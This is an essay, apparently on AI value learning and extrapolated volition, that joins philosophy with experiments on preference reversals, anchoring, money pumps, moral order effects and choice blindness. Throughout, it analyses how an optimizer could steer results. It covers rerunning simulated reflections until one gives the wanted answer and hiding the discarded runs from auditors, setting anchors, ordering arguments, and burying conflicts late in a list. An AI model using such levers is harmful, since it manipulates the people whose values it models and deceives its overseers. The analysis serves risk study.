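Philosophers had already raised similar problems for the view that a person's good is whatever she would want for herself with full information. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that to compare possible lives, a person would have to know what each was like from the inside. But living one life can keep her from appreciating another. Someone who has lived in a big city can't experience an Amish life as it feels to a person who has never known the alternatives. If she lived the lives one after another, the order would matter. If she forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end, the shock might leave her unfit to judge. She might also see her original life as we would see life with severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead.

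Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) argues that people appreciate lives through their own character and abilities, and that nobody can have all the traits needed to appreciate every life. Someone who had them all might differ so much from the original person that her opinion would have no special authority.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that the endpoint of reflection can serve as the standard for what someone should value. If the right answer is whatever he would think at the end, he has nothing independent to check his reflection against. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light instead of happy puppies, and can't explain why in terms the ordinary Carlsmith would understand. It may have discovered something wonderful or gone mad,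 and it is unclear what would make either description true.

He also imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, would turn her into an egoist. She would call the change brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. Any procedure for idealizing her has to either include the novel or leave it out.

Carlsmith considers three ways to settle such questions, and finds problems with each:

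- The designers could look for a procedure that the facts alone single out. But facts about the world don't determine how to weigh simple principles against intuitions, or one desire against another.
- They could use the procedure that the person now prefers. But she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about everything else, and her present preference may be a mistake.
- They could use the procedure that her idealized self would prefer. But they can't identify that self without first choosing a procedure, just as a group that disagrees about voting rules can't settle the matter by using the best voting rule.

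A procedure can also easily produce a person who approves of it. Someone who brainwashed Fred into caring only about paperclips could probably also make him grateful for it. The person's reflective endorsement is therefore weak evidence that nobody steered the process.

Defining wisdom as what a wiser Fred would consider wise is circular. Yudkowsky tries to avoid this by giving the procedure a definite starting point, the present Fred. The AI estimates what he would consider wise if he knew more and thought faster, then repeats this with the improved Fred. But something still has to choose what Fred learns next in each round.

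### Reasons to expect agreement

Reflection may nonetheless bring people's values closer together. Yudkowsky points out that many disagreements rest on factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. He also thinks that kindness adds up across people, whereas hatreds tend to cancel out because different groups hate each other. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* adds that human brains are very similar, that people's moral views have already converged a lot, and that negotiation and trade can produce good compromises. Since the universe is very large, people who want different lives could often each have what they want.

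These are good reasons to expect a fair procedure to find some agreement, but weaker evidence that one person would reach the same conclusion by different routes. Because human brains are similar, an order of arguments that sways one person may sway most others, which could even help someone trying to steer the result. If the AI extrapolated everyone using the same order, their agreement could come from the order, and the AI would mistake it for coherence. Using different orders for different people would expose this.

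Carlsmith accepts that idealized selves could agree on a great deal but not everything. For example, hardly any plausible version of him would devote its life to eating bricks. This counts against the strong claim that idealization can lead to any conclusion, at least for procedures someone would sincerely propose.

A more cautious procedure might limit how much people's values change. In reflective equilibrium, a method that the philosopher John Rawls made famous, a person adjusts her general principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. A commenter on Armstrong's essay considers this more conservative than extrapolated volition. In the commenter's view, extrapolated volition changes a person's ordinary desires to match her wishes about what to desire, while reflective equilibrium can change either, so it usually needs to change less. Armstrong, for example,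 could keep his conviction that destroying all life is wrong and give up the principle that he should care about everything equally.

Reflective equilibrium doesn't determine whether to revise a principle or the judgment that conflicts with it, though. The eighteenth-century man could make his views consistent by abandoning the principle that all people have rights. Someone steering the process could also choose which cases to bring up first. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky refers to humanity's "possible reflective equilibria" and wants the AI to look for what has the most coherent support across them.

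Arbital applies a similar caution to someone who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could explain that her preferences form a cycle and see what she then asks for. If her answer varied wildly depending on how this was explained, the helper could fall back on something simpler, such as offering all three toppings at once, giving her the one she would enjoy most, or letting her pick while making sure nothing was poisonous. Letting her pick makes sense for pizza but doesn't help an AI that has to act on one answer for everyone. The other two fallbacks could give different results, so the designers would have to choose between them.

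Some path dependence is also harmless. A woman might become a devoted doctor or a devoted teacher depending on whom she meets at 18, and neither life would be a mistake. Yudkowsky accepts this at the scale of humanity. He says that even a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might affect the ultimate outcome, and that if there are several satisfactory endpoints, he doesn't mind which one people reach. This is a good reply to the view that extrapolation must have a single correct result. But it answers the worry about steering only if every reachable endpoint is acceptable. Otherwise, an optimizer that chooses the path can make a bad endpoint certain, even if people would be unlikely to reach it by chance.

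### When a language model does the reflecting

Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would model each person's mind in as much detail as necessary. Someone could now easily try a cruder version by giving a language model a record of what Fred has said and written, showing it some arguments, and having it predict what Fred would conclude.

Simulating Fred would make order effects much easier to detect. The real Fred can consider the case for giving up meat for the first time only once, whereas a simulated Fred can start afresh for every order. If one order in 15 leads him to keep eating meat, 44 runs, each in a random order, give a 95% chance of seeing that result at least once.

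The same reruns help an attacker. An optimizer with the goal of keeping Fred eating meat can try random orders until a run ends with that result. This takes only 15 runs on average, even with no information about how he reflects. The optimizer can then present that run as Fred's considered view. An auditor who saw only this transcript might find every step plausible and never learn about the discarded runs.

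Agreement between simulated people is also harder to interpret than agreement between real ones. If the same model plays everybody, they may agree because of the model's tendencies. Presenting material to them in different orders wouldn't expose this, because the same tendencies could shape every run. Yudkowsky anticipated a related problem. An AI might have to use simplified models to avoid creating sentient simulations, and he worried that the simplification could introduce systematic biases.

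When a simulated Fred differs only slightly from the real one, researchers can test the simulation by giving both the same argument and comparing their responses, but they can't do this for a Fred who has studied for fifty years. The record of Fred's behaviour doesn't settle how he would respond to arguments unlike any he has met, so the model has to rely on what it learned from other people's writing, and different models may predict different responses.

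Fred could also read the simulated reflection and say whether he agrees with it. This would be a real check if he rejected it, but his agreement would be harder to interpret, because he would have just read the arguments in the order the optimizer chose.

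## Laboratory experiments on preference reversals

Fred and the tenant are invented, but psychologists and economists have spent more than fifty years measuring how far real people's answers move when only the question changes. Most of this work uses pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. One, the safe bet, offers a high chance of a modest win. The other, the long shot, offers a low chance of a large one. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs like this one, in which points stood for money:

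| | Chance of winning | Win | Loss otherwise | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe bet | 35 in 36 | 400 | 100 | 386 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36 | 1,600 | 150 | 385 |

In the largest experiment in Lichtenstein and Slovic's 1971 paper, 173 students chose between pairs of bets. Each pair had a safe bet, with a high chance of a small win, and a long shot, with a low chance of a large one. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Nobody played for real money. If choices and prices expressed the same values, students would have put the higher price on whichever bet they had chosen. But 127 of them put the higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot and pricing the safe bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it.

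Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people setting a price for a bet start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough to allow for the odds. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. One student defended his price for a long shot by saying it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter pointed out that his chance of winning was only 7 in 36, he admitted he hadn't been thinking about the odds.

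They then repeated the experiment with 14 students, a roulette wheel and real winnings of up to $8. Each student made every choice and set every price three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers and invited him to change them. The experimenter spun the wheel to set an offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, he sold the bet for the amount offered, and otherwise he played it. His price affected whether he sold but not how much he received, so he had no reason to exaggerate. Even so, the students put the higher price on the long shot in 27 of the 48 cases in which they had chosen the safe bet. They made the opposite reversal in 4 of the 36 cases in which they had chosen the long shot.

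Careless answers would also produce some reversals. But *Attentional shifts and preference reversals* (2021) points out that researchers need to explain why one kind of reversal is so much more common than the other.

### Casinos and sceptical economists

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), Lichtenstein and Slovic moved the game to the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran it and players staked their own money. Forty-four people, including seven dealers, completed at least one game, which took one to four hours. When players chose the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 81% of the time. They made the opposite reversal only 10% of the time.

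The casino game also included bad bets, which lose money on average. Players offered to pay too much to get rid of the bad long shots, apparently because they now started from the large amount they could lose. This is evidence against another explanation, that players asked high prices because they wanted to keep their bets and enjoy playing them, since that would have made them reluctant to pay to get rid of the bad long shots. In 76% of the cases in which players had chosen the bad long shot over the bad safe bet, their prices ranked the safe bet higher.

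Economists suspected that preference reversals came from poor experiments. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, expected the effect to vanish, or at least shrink greatly, under stricter controls and with stronger incentives. Instead, people who had chosen the safe bet reversed in 56% of cases without real money at stake and in 70% with it. The increase may partly reflect how Grether and Plott counted reversals, but the effect clearly persisted.

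### Wrong prices or a true cycle

Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the long shot at $8 and the safe bet at $4. Her preferences may form a true cycle, in which she would take the long shot over $6, $6 over the safe bet, and the safe bet over the long shot. Or her choices may be consistent, and one of her prices may not match them. Tversky and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by also asking people to choose between each bet and a sum of money between the two prices.

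| Long shot or $6? | Safe bet or $6? | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long shot | $6 | True cycle |
| $6 | $6 | She overpriced the long shot |
| Long shot | Safe bet | She underpriced the safe bet |
| $6 | Safe bet | Both prices were wrong |

Overpricing of the long shot caused most of the reversals, and true cycles accounted for only about 10%.

If people misprice, an optimizer attacking a value learner has to ask them for prices to make the learner conclude that they prefer long shots, so a designer can block the attack by allowing only choices. If people's preferences are truly cyclic, that rule doesn't help, because the optimizer can lead them around the cycle with choices alone.

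The method used in the 1990 study could have missed some cycles, so its result is less reassuring than it looks. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, point out that a person's choices may cycle only when the sum of money falls within a narrow range, which differs from person to person. An experiment with a few preset sums could easily miss that range. The payments in the 1990 study also depended only on which bet participants priced higher, so participants had no incentive to get the amounts right.

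Loomes and Pogrebna asked 184 people to value two bets in two ways. The long shot offered a 25% chance of £50, and the safe bet offered an 80% chance of £12. In one method, people repeatedly chose between each bet and sure sums from £4 to £11, and Loomes and Pogrebna estimated the sum at which each person would take the bet half the time. In the other method, people stated the value directly by moving a slider. They also chose between the two bets eight times.

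| | Values inferred from repeated choices | Values stated directly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average value of the long shot | £6.55 | £18.32 |
| Average value of the safe bet | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| People who made the usual reversal | 12 | 117 |
| People who made the opposite reversal | 1 | 1 |

The instructions avoided mentioning buying, selling or prices, so asking for a value was enough to produce the effect. The effect was so strong in 85 people that they chose the safe bet all eight times, yet valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safe bet could pay.

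If people traded at their average stated values, an exploiter could sell someone the long shot for £18.32, swap it for the safe bet, which she prefers, and buy the safe bet back for £8.87, making £9.45 a round. If they traded at the values inferred from their choices instead, he would lose £1.63 a round.

Checking whether a person's answers to one type of question agree with one another might not expose the problem. People who stated a high value for one long shot also tended to state a high value for another, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean that people ranked in exactly the same order on both). But the correlation between the stated and inferred values of the same long shot was only 0.17. Each way of asking therefore produces consistent answers, but the two sets of answers are only weakly related. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to call either set the true preferences.

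The wider literature shows a similar dependence on method. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates of how people respond to sums of money and to probabilities, drawn from 166 papers covering about 52,000 people. The best predictor of a study's estimates was the method used to elicit them. For the measure of how quickly extra money loses its appeal, method accounted for 37% of the explained variation, or about 18% of all the variation between studies. Imai and colleagues warn that method may not have caused all of this, since studies with different methods may also differ in other ways.

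### Arbitrary anchors and orderly choices

An irrelevant number can also change how much people will pay for an option. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that their answer might decide whether they actually bought one of the products. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. But more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, so the number changed how much they would pay but had almost no effect on how they ranked the two products.

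Ariely and colleagues ruled out ignorance of keyboard prices as the explanation by paying people to listen to an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. After playing a sample to 132 people, they asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others whether they would for 50 cents, and asked the rest neither question. People asked about 50 cents went on to demand about 60 cents on average, and those asked about 10 cents demanded about 40. The gap didn't close over nine rounds, although everyone demanded more for longer noises.

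In a further experiment, 90 people priced the same three noises, some starting with the shortest and others with the longest. The order also affected the prices they gave.

| Length of noise | Average price, shortest first | Average price, longest first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

The two groups gave fairly similar first prices, $3.78 and $5.16, although one was pricing a noise six times as long. Each group then set its later prices to fit its first. This is a very simple form of path dependence, since everyone answered the same three questions and only the order differed.

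Ariely and colleagues conclude that the first answer in an unfamiliar area is partly arbitrary, and that people keep their later answers consistent with it. When they gave people three different anchors in turn, the first anchor still affected the third price more than the third anchor did. If they are right, a steerer gains most by asking the first question. The victim's later answers could then pass every consistency test and still depend on a number the steerer supplied.

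After pricing the noises, people ranked 300 seconds of noise against irritations such as missing a bus or finding that they had bought spoiled milk. But neither the anchor nor the order detectably changed the noise's rank. This limits the attack to questions about amounts, at least in this experiment.

Later work suggests that the original effects were unusually large. Maniadis's *Anchoring in Economics* reports a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which the overall effect was moderate and smaller than in the early studies. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes the results for preferences as inconsistent, in contrast to the robust effects of anchors on factual estimates. In the meta-analysis, non-random anchors and experiments outside the laboratory were associated with larger effects, while financial incentives made no discernible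 difference. An attacker may therefore achieve larger effects than these averages, since attacks would take place outside the laboratory and an attacker has no reason to use a random number.

### Do people's choices form cycles?

In 1969, Amos Tversky tried to produce true preference cycles using five bets, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The odds of neighbouring bets differed by only 1 in 24, so someone might ignore the difference and take the larger prize. The odds of the first and last bets differed too much to ignore, so the same person might choose the last bet over the first. Most of his eight participants showed this pattern over many repetitions. But he had picked them from a group of 18 because they showed signs of it in a preliminary test, so the experiment proved that such people exist but not how common they are.

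Noise makes cycles hard to count. Loomes and Pogrebna give an example of 100 people who each have consistent underlying preferences but vary somewhat from one occasion to the next. If an experimenter asks each of them three questions once, 12 or 13 people may produce a cycle in one direction and only two or three in the other. This imbalance would look like evidence of systematic cycles, even though nobody's underlying preferences are cyclical.

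Researchers therefore repeat the questions and often test weak stochastic transitivity. If someone picks X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, she should pick X over Z at least half the time. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued in 2011 that even this is too strict. Suppose a diner is equally likely to be in any of three moods, with these rankings of soup, pasta and curry:

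- soup, then pasta, then curry
- pasta, then curry, then soup
- curry, then soup, then pasta

Suppose a person ranks soup, pasta and curry consistently in every mood, but her ranking changes with her mood. She could pick soup over pasta two thirds of the time, pasta over curry two thirds of the time, and curry over soup two thirds of the time. Her most frequent choices form a cycle, so she would fail a test of whether they are transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues tested whether people's choices could come from a mixture of such rankings, and found that nearly all of their participants' choices could.

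On this account the diner isn't irrational, but an optimizer willing to keep making offers can exploit her variable preferences almost as well as cyclic ones. Suppose her mood changes at random between offers, and she will pay a small fee to swap her dish for one she currently prefers. A waiter can still trade her curry for her soup, then pasta for the curry, then soup for the pasta, and collect a fee each time. She refuses a third of his offers, so a full round takes 4.5 offers on average, compared with three if her preferences were cyclic.

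Loomes and Pogrebna found that few people failed even the stricter test with the usual kind of bets. In the experiment with 184 people, the 13 who reversed when values came from repeated choices failed it. In an earlier experiment with 101 people, ten failed, and the largest discrepancy was £1.50. Ordinary shoppers may seldom meet options as likely to produce cyclic preferences as Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries, but an optimizer that designs its own offers could search for such options.

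### What it costs real people

Shopping records give an idea of how much an exploiter could gain from ordinary inconsistency. Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed a money pump index for this in 2011. Suppose apples cost $2 and pears $1 in one week, and a shopper buys ten apples. The next week the prices are the other way round, and she buys ten pears. Each week she spends $20, although the fruit she buys in the other week would have cost her only $10. A trader who bought each fruit when it was cheap and sold it to her when it was dear would make $20 from her $40 of spending, so her index is 50%. For two weeks with prices p₁ and p₂ and purchases x₁ and x₂, the formula is:

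[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₁)] / (p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂)

Here p₁·x₂ means the cost of the second week's purchases at the first week's prices. When Echenique and colleagues applied the index to households' food purchases, they found many inconsistencies, but the amounts were typically only a few percent of spending. Some of the inconsistencies may not have been mistakes, since people like variety and their needs change. The index measures the gains available at the prices the households happened to face. No one was trying to exploit them, and a trader who could set the prices might find larger gains.

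After the roulette experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed the 11 students who had reversed and urged them to change their answers. Six did so after a little persuasion. Three changed only after the experimenter explained the pump, which would let her use their answers to take their points indefinitely. Two refused to change anything and insisted that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets. In one transcribed interview, the student had three times chosen the safe bet in the table at the start of this section, but his final prices were 550 points for the long shot and 400 for the safe bet. He would have lost 150 points in each round of the pump.

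In 1985 Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien traded against people whose choices and prices conflicted. People kept reversing about as often, but the gaps between their prices shrank, so they lost less money on each reversal. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu reported in 1990 that when they repeatedly took money from people through trades on the same pair of bets, the reversals almost disappeared after a few rounds. According to Collins and James (2015), a 1996 study by Cox and Grether also made reversals less frequent.

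So people can learn to resist a money pump, at least when it is this obvious. The participants saw the same two bets repeatedly, and each loss followed directly from their answers. An optimizer could vary the items and spread its offers over months. Memory seems to matter here, because Lu, Nieznański and Obidziński (2023), in *The Effects of Expected Value and Episodic Memory*, found that people who correctly remembered their earlier choices were less prone to reversals. A value learner that draws the wrong conclusion from the prices someone states takes no money from her at the time, so she gets no signal of the mistake.

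People can also learn to be consistent without discovering what they want. In one of their experiments, Ariely and colleagues had people bid against each other in small groups for the chance to be paid to listen to the noise. Competition brought the bids within each group closer together, but they still depended on the anchor. The average payment was 59 cents per noise in groups with a high anchor and 8 cents in groups with a low one.

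### From small bets to deep values

These experiments mostly support the weak claim that steering can settle only questions on which people were already torn. Lichtenstein and Slovic matched the average payoffs within each pair, so neither bet was clearly better. But the students didn't feel torn. They rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and felt just as strongly about choices they later reversed. So a designer can't find the vulnerable answers by asking people how sure they are.

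The stakes were also small. Even in the casino, where players could choose chips worth up to $5, nobody chose chips worth more than 25 cents, and the largest loss was $82.75. People may think harder about whether to have children or report a friend to the police. But they make the largest decisions of their lives only once or twice, so they have less chance to learn from the results than Chu and Chu's participants, who could practise pricing bets.

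If earlier decisions constrain later ones, as Ariely and colleagues suggest, someone who has often thought about cruelty to animals and acted on her conclusions should have views on that subject that are hard to change. Her views would be easier to change on a question she had never faced, such as how much money a city should spend to save one species of frog. Reversals do occur with public goods, as in the choices between clean air and computers, and Loomes and Pogrebna warn that governments relying on stated values could fund projects that citizens wouldn't choose.

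A value learner has to know how much people care about each thing as well as how they rank them, because it must decide how much of one to give up for another. Nearly all the students ranked the keyboard above the trackball, but they gave very different answers about what either was worth. An optimizer that could influence only such amounts could still change policy substantially without changing anyone's mind about what is good or bad. None of these experiments tried to reverse a firm moral conviction, though, and few lasted longer than an afternoon, so they can't show how far a longer and more determined effort would get.

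## Experiments on what reflection does to inconsistent judgements

When Lichtenstein and Slovic confronted 11 students with their reversed preferences, nine eventually changed their answers. A designer might hope to do the same on a larger scale, by showing people where their judgements conflict and learning from their answers after reflection. This works only if reflection removes the conflict, and it is safe only if the person, rather than whoever runs the session, decides how to resolve it.

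### Savage's second thoughts

At a conference in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais put a puzzle about four gambles to the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage later redrew it as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
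| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage had preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. These preferences violated his own sure-thing principle, under which people should ignore any tickets that pay the same whichever gamble they choose. Tickets 12–100 pay the same within each pair, and without them Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Once he saw this, Savage decided he preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 and called his earlier preference an error.

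He could have satisfied the principle equally well by switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because the principle only requires the two choices to match. The table that persuaded him was also only one way to frame the gambles, which Allais had described in percentages.

Savage's original choices conflicted with a principle he accepted, but they weren't strictly inconsistent, because someone could rank the gambles 1, 2, 4, 3 and stick to that ranking. How people resolve such conflicts therefore depends partly on how much they like the principle.

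### Arguments for and against

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Tversky gave the puzzle to 29 people, with no real money at stake. At first, 59% chose as Savage had in Paris. This group then read an argument for the sure-thing principle by a fictional Dr S, while the others read a defence of Allais's pattern by a fictional Dr A. Most people in both groups kept their original choices, and Dr A's argument was marginally more persuasive.

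In a second experiment, 39 other people rated the two arguments before choosing. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but then mostly chose as Savage recommended. The samples are too small for firm conclusions, but the results suggest it may matter whether people hear the arguments before or after they first choose.

Humphrey and Kruse (2024) repeated the first experiment with 147 people and real money.

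| First choices | Argument they then read | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 87 people followed the principle | Allais's, against it | 33 (38%) stopped following it |
| 60 people violated the principle | Savage's, for it | 32 (53%) started following it |

The number of people who followed the principle went from 87 to 86, because the arguments led almost as many people to adopt it as to abandon it. Someone who wanted a particular result could have shifted the total much further by choosing who read an argument. Assuming that people who read no argument kept their original position, 119 of the 147 people (81%) would have ended up following the principle if only the violators had read one, compared with 54 (37%) if only the followers had.

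Some people may have switched just to please the experimenters. If that were the whole explanation, both arguments should have been about equally effective, but Savage's was significantly more effective. Kruse also found in a separate experiment that people who read both arguments switched about as often as people who read only the opposing one. But whether people switch out of conviction or politeness makes no difference to a steerer if the value learner records both in the same way.

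### Rules that people choose for themselves

People might resist an expert's principle but still want to follow their own. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, therefore had 110 people, mostly undergraduates, choose their rules first. For each of six standard rules of rational choice, participants decided whether to let the rule determine a choice or to make it themselves. The rules included transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which someone who picks fish from a menu of fish, steak and pasta should still pick fish when the pasta runs out.

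Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Finally, they saw each conflict between their choices and the rules they had accepted. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

About 85% of participants accepted each rule, but accepting a rule didn't help them follow it. They violated accepted rules 30% of the time and declined rules 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table shows what they did about the conflicts, leaving out a few mixed responses.

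| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence (close to Savage's principle) | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance (take the lottery with better odds throughout) | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
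| Opposites of the six rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

The result for transitivity matters most for money pumps, since it suggests that many people would break a cycle if someone pointed it out. But people can break a cycle in more than one way. The tenant in the earlier example prefers flat C to A, A to B, and B to C. Her favourite becomes A if she reverses the first preference, B if she reverses the second, and C if she reverses the third. Any of these reversals makes her consistent, so an agent who suggests which comparison to reconsider can influence which flat she ends up wanting.

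The last row of the table shows the results of Nielsen and Rehbeck's check for experimenter pressure. They offered participants the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". Only about 10% accepted these, so participants weren't agreeing to everything. But when participants' choices conflicted with an absurd rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit the rule 20% of the time.

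People who accept absurd rules may be unusually obedient or confused, so it helps to look at those who accepted both a rule and its opposite. They changed their choices to fit the sensible rule in 40% of conflicts and the absurd one in 19%. A general willingness to follow whatever rule they were shown could therefore account for almost half of this group's changes toward the sensible rule.

For the independence rule, it could account for all of them. In an online version, 500 participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31% as well. Someone who could get people to accept either the rule or its opposite could apparently have moved their choices in either direction. Getting them to accept the opposite would be harder, since 75% accepted the rule and only 25% accepted its opposite.

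One participant said that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and that the rule had settled them. If this is typical, rules mostly decide questions on which people were already torn, as the weak claim about steering predicts. People also seemed to get tired of repairing conflicts. In a version where declining a rule cost $1, they left 33% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity for a given rule and 65% at the last. An assistant could therefore make a particular conflict more likely to survive by putting it at the end of a long list.

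### How well the result holds up

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. They found that people repaired violations of the standard rule significantly more often than violations of its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. For some of the other rules, so few people had accepted the opposite that a real difference would have been hard to detect.

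They then tested independence of irrelevant alternatives again with 451 people online. On average, participants repaired 21% of their violations of the rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite. The standardized difference, which divides the gap between the averages by the spread of individual results, fell from 1.30 in the original data to 0.50. The absurd opposite was accepted by 51% of participants, compared with 12% in the laboratory. Online participants may therefore accept a bad rule much more readily than students in a supervised session.

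Bayle and colleagues suspect that complexity explains much of the difference between rules. Transitivity is easy to grasp, while independence requires people to think about mixtures of lotteries. If so, people may leave some conflicts unresolved because they don't understand them. An assistant that explained such a conflict would then have a lot of influence over what they did next.

Changing how people reflect can reverse the overall conclusion. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) removed the absurd rules, which might have made the standard ones look better by comparison. They also let people revisit all their choices related to a rule, including those that didn't conflict with it, and chose lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules.

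In one pair, both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30. The first also offers a 42% chance of €9 and the second a 38% chance, so dominance favours the first. But anyone who picks the first has a 20% chance of getting nothing and learning that the second would have paid €30. Someone who hates regret might reasonably pick the second.

Herweg and colleagues classed a violation as a mistake if the person later changed the choices and ended up endorsing the rule, and as intentional if the person kept the choices and ended up rejecting the rule. About 70% of the violations that fitted one of these patterns were intentional. Nielsen and Rehbeck had found that changing the choices was far more common than rejecting the rule. The two experiments differ in many ways, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most, but a designer could find a respectable procedure to support describing people's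 violations as either errors or values, whichever the designer preferred.

Experiments can also prompt reflection without asking people to obey a rule. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, showed participants their own inconsistent answers to hypothetical questions and let them reconsider. On average, participants moved towards consistency, though someone still has to decide which answers to put side by side when using this method.

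### The order of moral cases

Lottery choices are very different from the values that an extrapolation procedure is supposed to find. Experiments on professional philosophers come closest to directly testing whether those values can be steered.

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, the only way to stop it is to push a man in front of it. Many people accept Switch and reject Push. The doctrine of double effect is one way to justify the distinction. It holds that causing harm as a side effect of doing good can be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means to that good is not.

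Philosophers who rely on intuitions about moral cases have argued that their training protects them from irrelevant influences. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this reply the expertise defence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested it by varying the order in which philosophers and two comparison groups judged cases about double effect, moral luck, and the difference between acting and failing to act. Order affected all three groups by similar amounts. Even philosophers with a doctorate and a specialization or competence in ethics were no less affected overall.

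The order of the cases also substantially influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, even though they all had the same information, nobody lied to them or argued with them, and they were about as practised at moral reflection as anyone alive. A value learner that asked for their principles and applied them to new cases would have carried the effect of an arbitrary order over to questions the philosophers had never been asked.

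Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider different versions of the scenario and different ways of describing it. This extra reflection reduced neither order effects nor framing effects, which they tested by describing a public-health programme by either the lives it saves or the deaths it allows. As with the students choosing between bets, confidence didn't help either. The effects were no smaller among participants who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand or who claimed expertise on the very issue.

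In 2022, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases and reached a slightly more favourable verdict on the ethicists. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, but in some cases they did a little better than laypeople.

The trolley results also show a limit to the effect of order. Diverting the trolley becomes less acceptable when people judge it right after Push, as Mihailov (2023) notes. But people who have just approved of diverting the trolley still reject pushing the man. Order could therefore undermine a lukewarm approval but not overcome a strong objection. The principles at stake were also ones that respectable philosophers already defend, and nobody ended up endorsing a principle that would have seemed monstrous beforehand.

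### Defending answers they never gave

In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly change people's answers, rather than just the order of the cases, and see whether people notice. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) gave 160 people a paper survey of moral opinions and used a hidden strip of paper to reverse the meaning of two statements after people had rated them. If someone had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden, her survey would then show that she had agreed it should be permitted.

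When asked to explain their answers, participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. An auditor who treated those arguments as proof of reflective endorsement would have accepted answers that had been reversed with a strip of paper.

People who miss a switched answer might just not be paying attention, so Strandberg and colleagues (2018) tested whether the false answers changed people's later opinions. They altered some of the answers 140 people had given about political issues, and the participants corrected only about half of the changes. When participants rated the issues again, both later in the session and a week afterwards, their opinions had shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had been asked to give reasons for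 the answers. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results.

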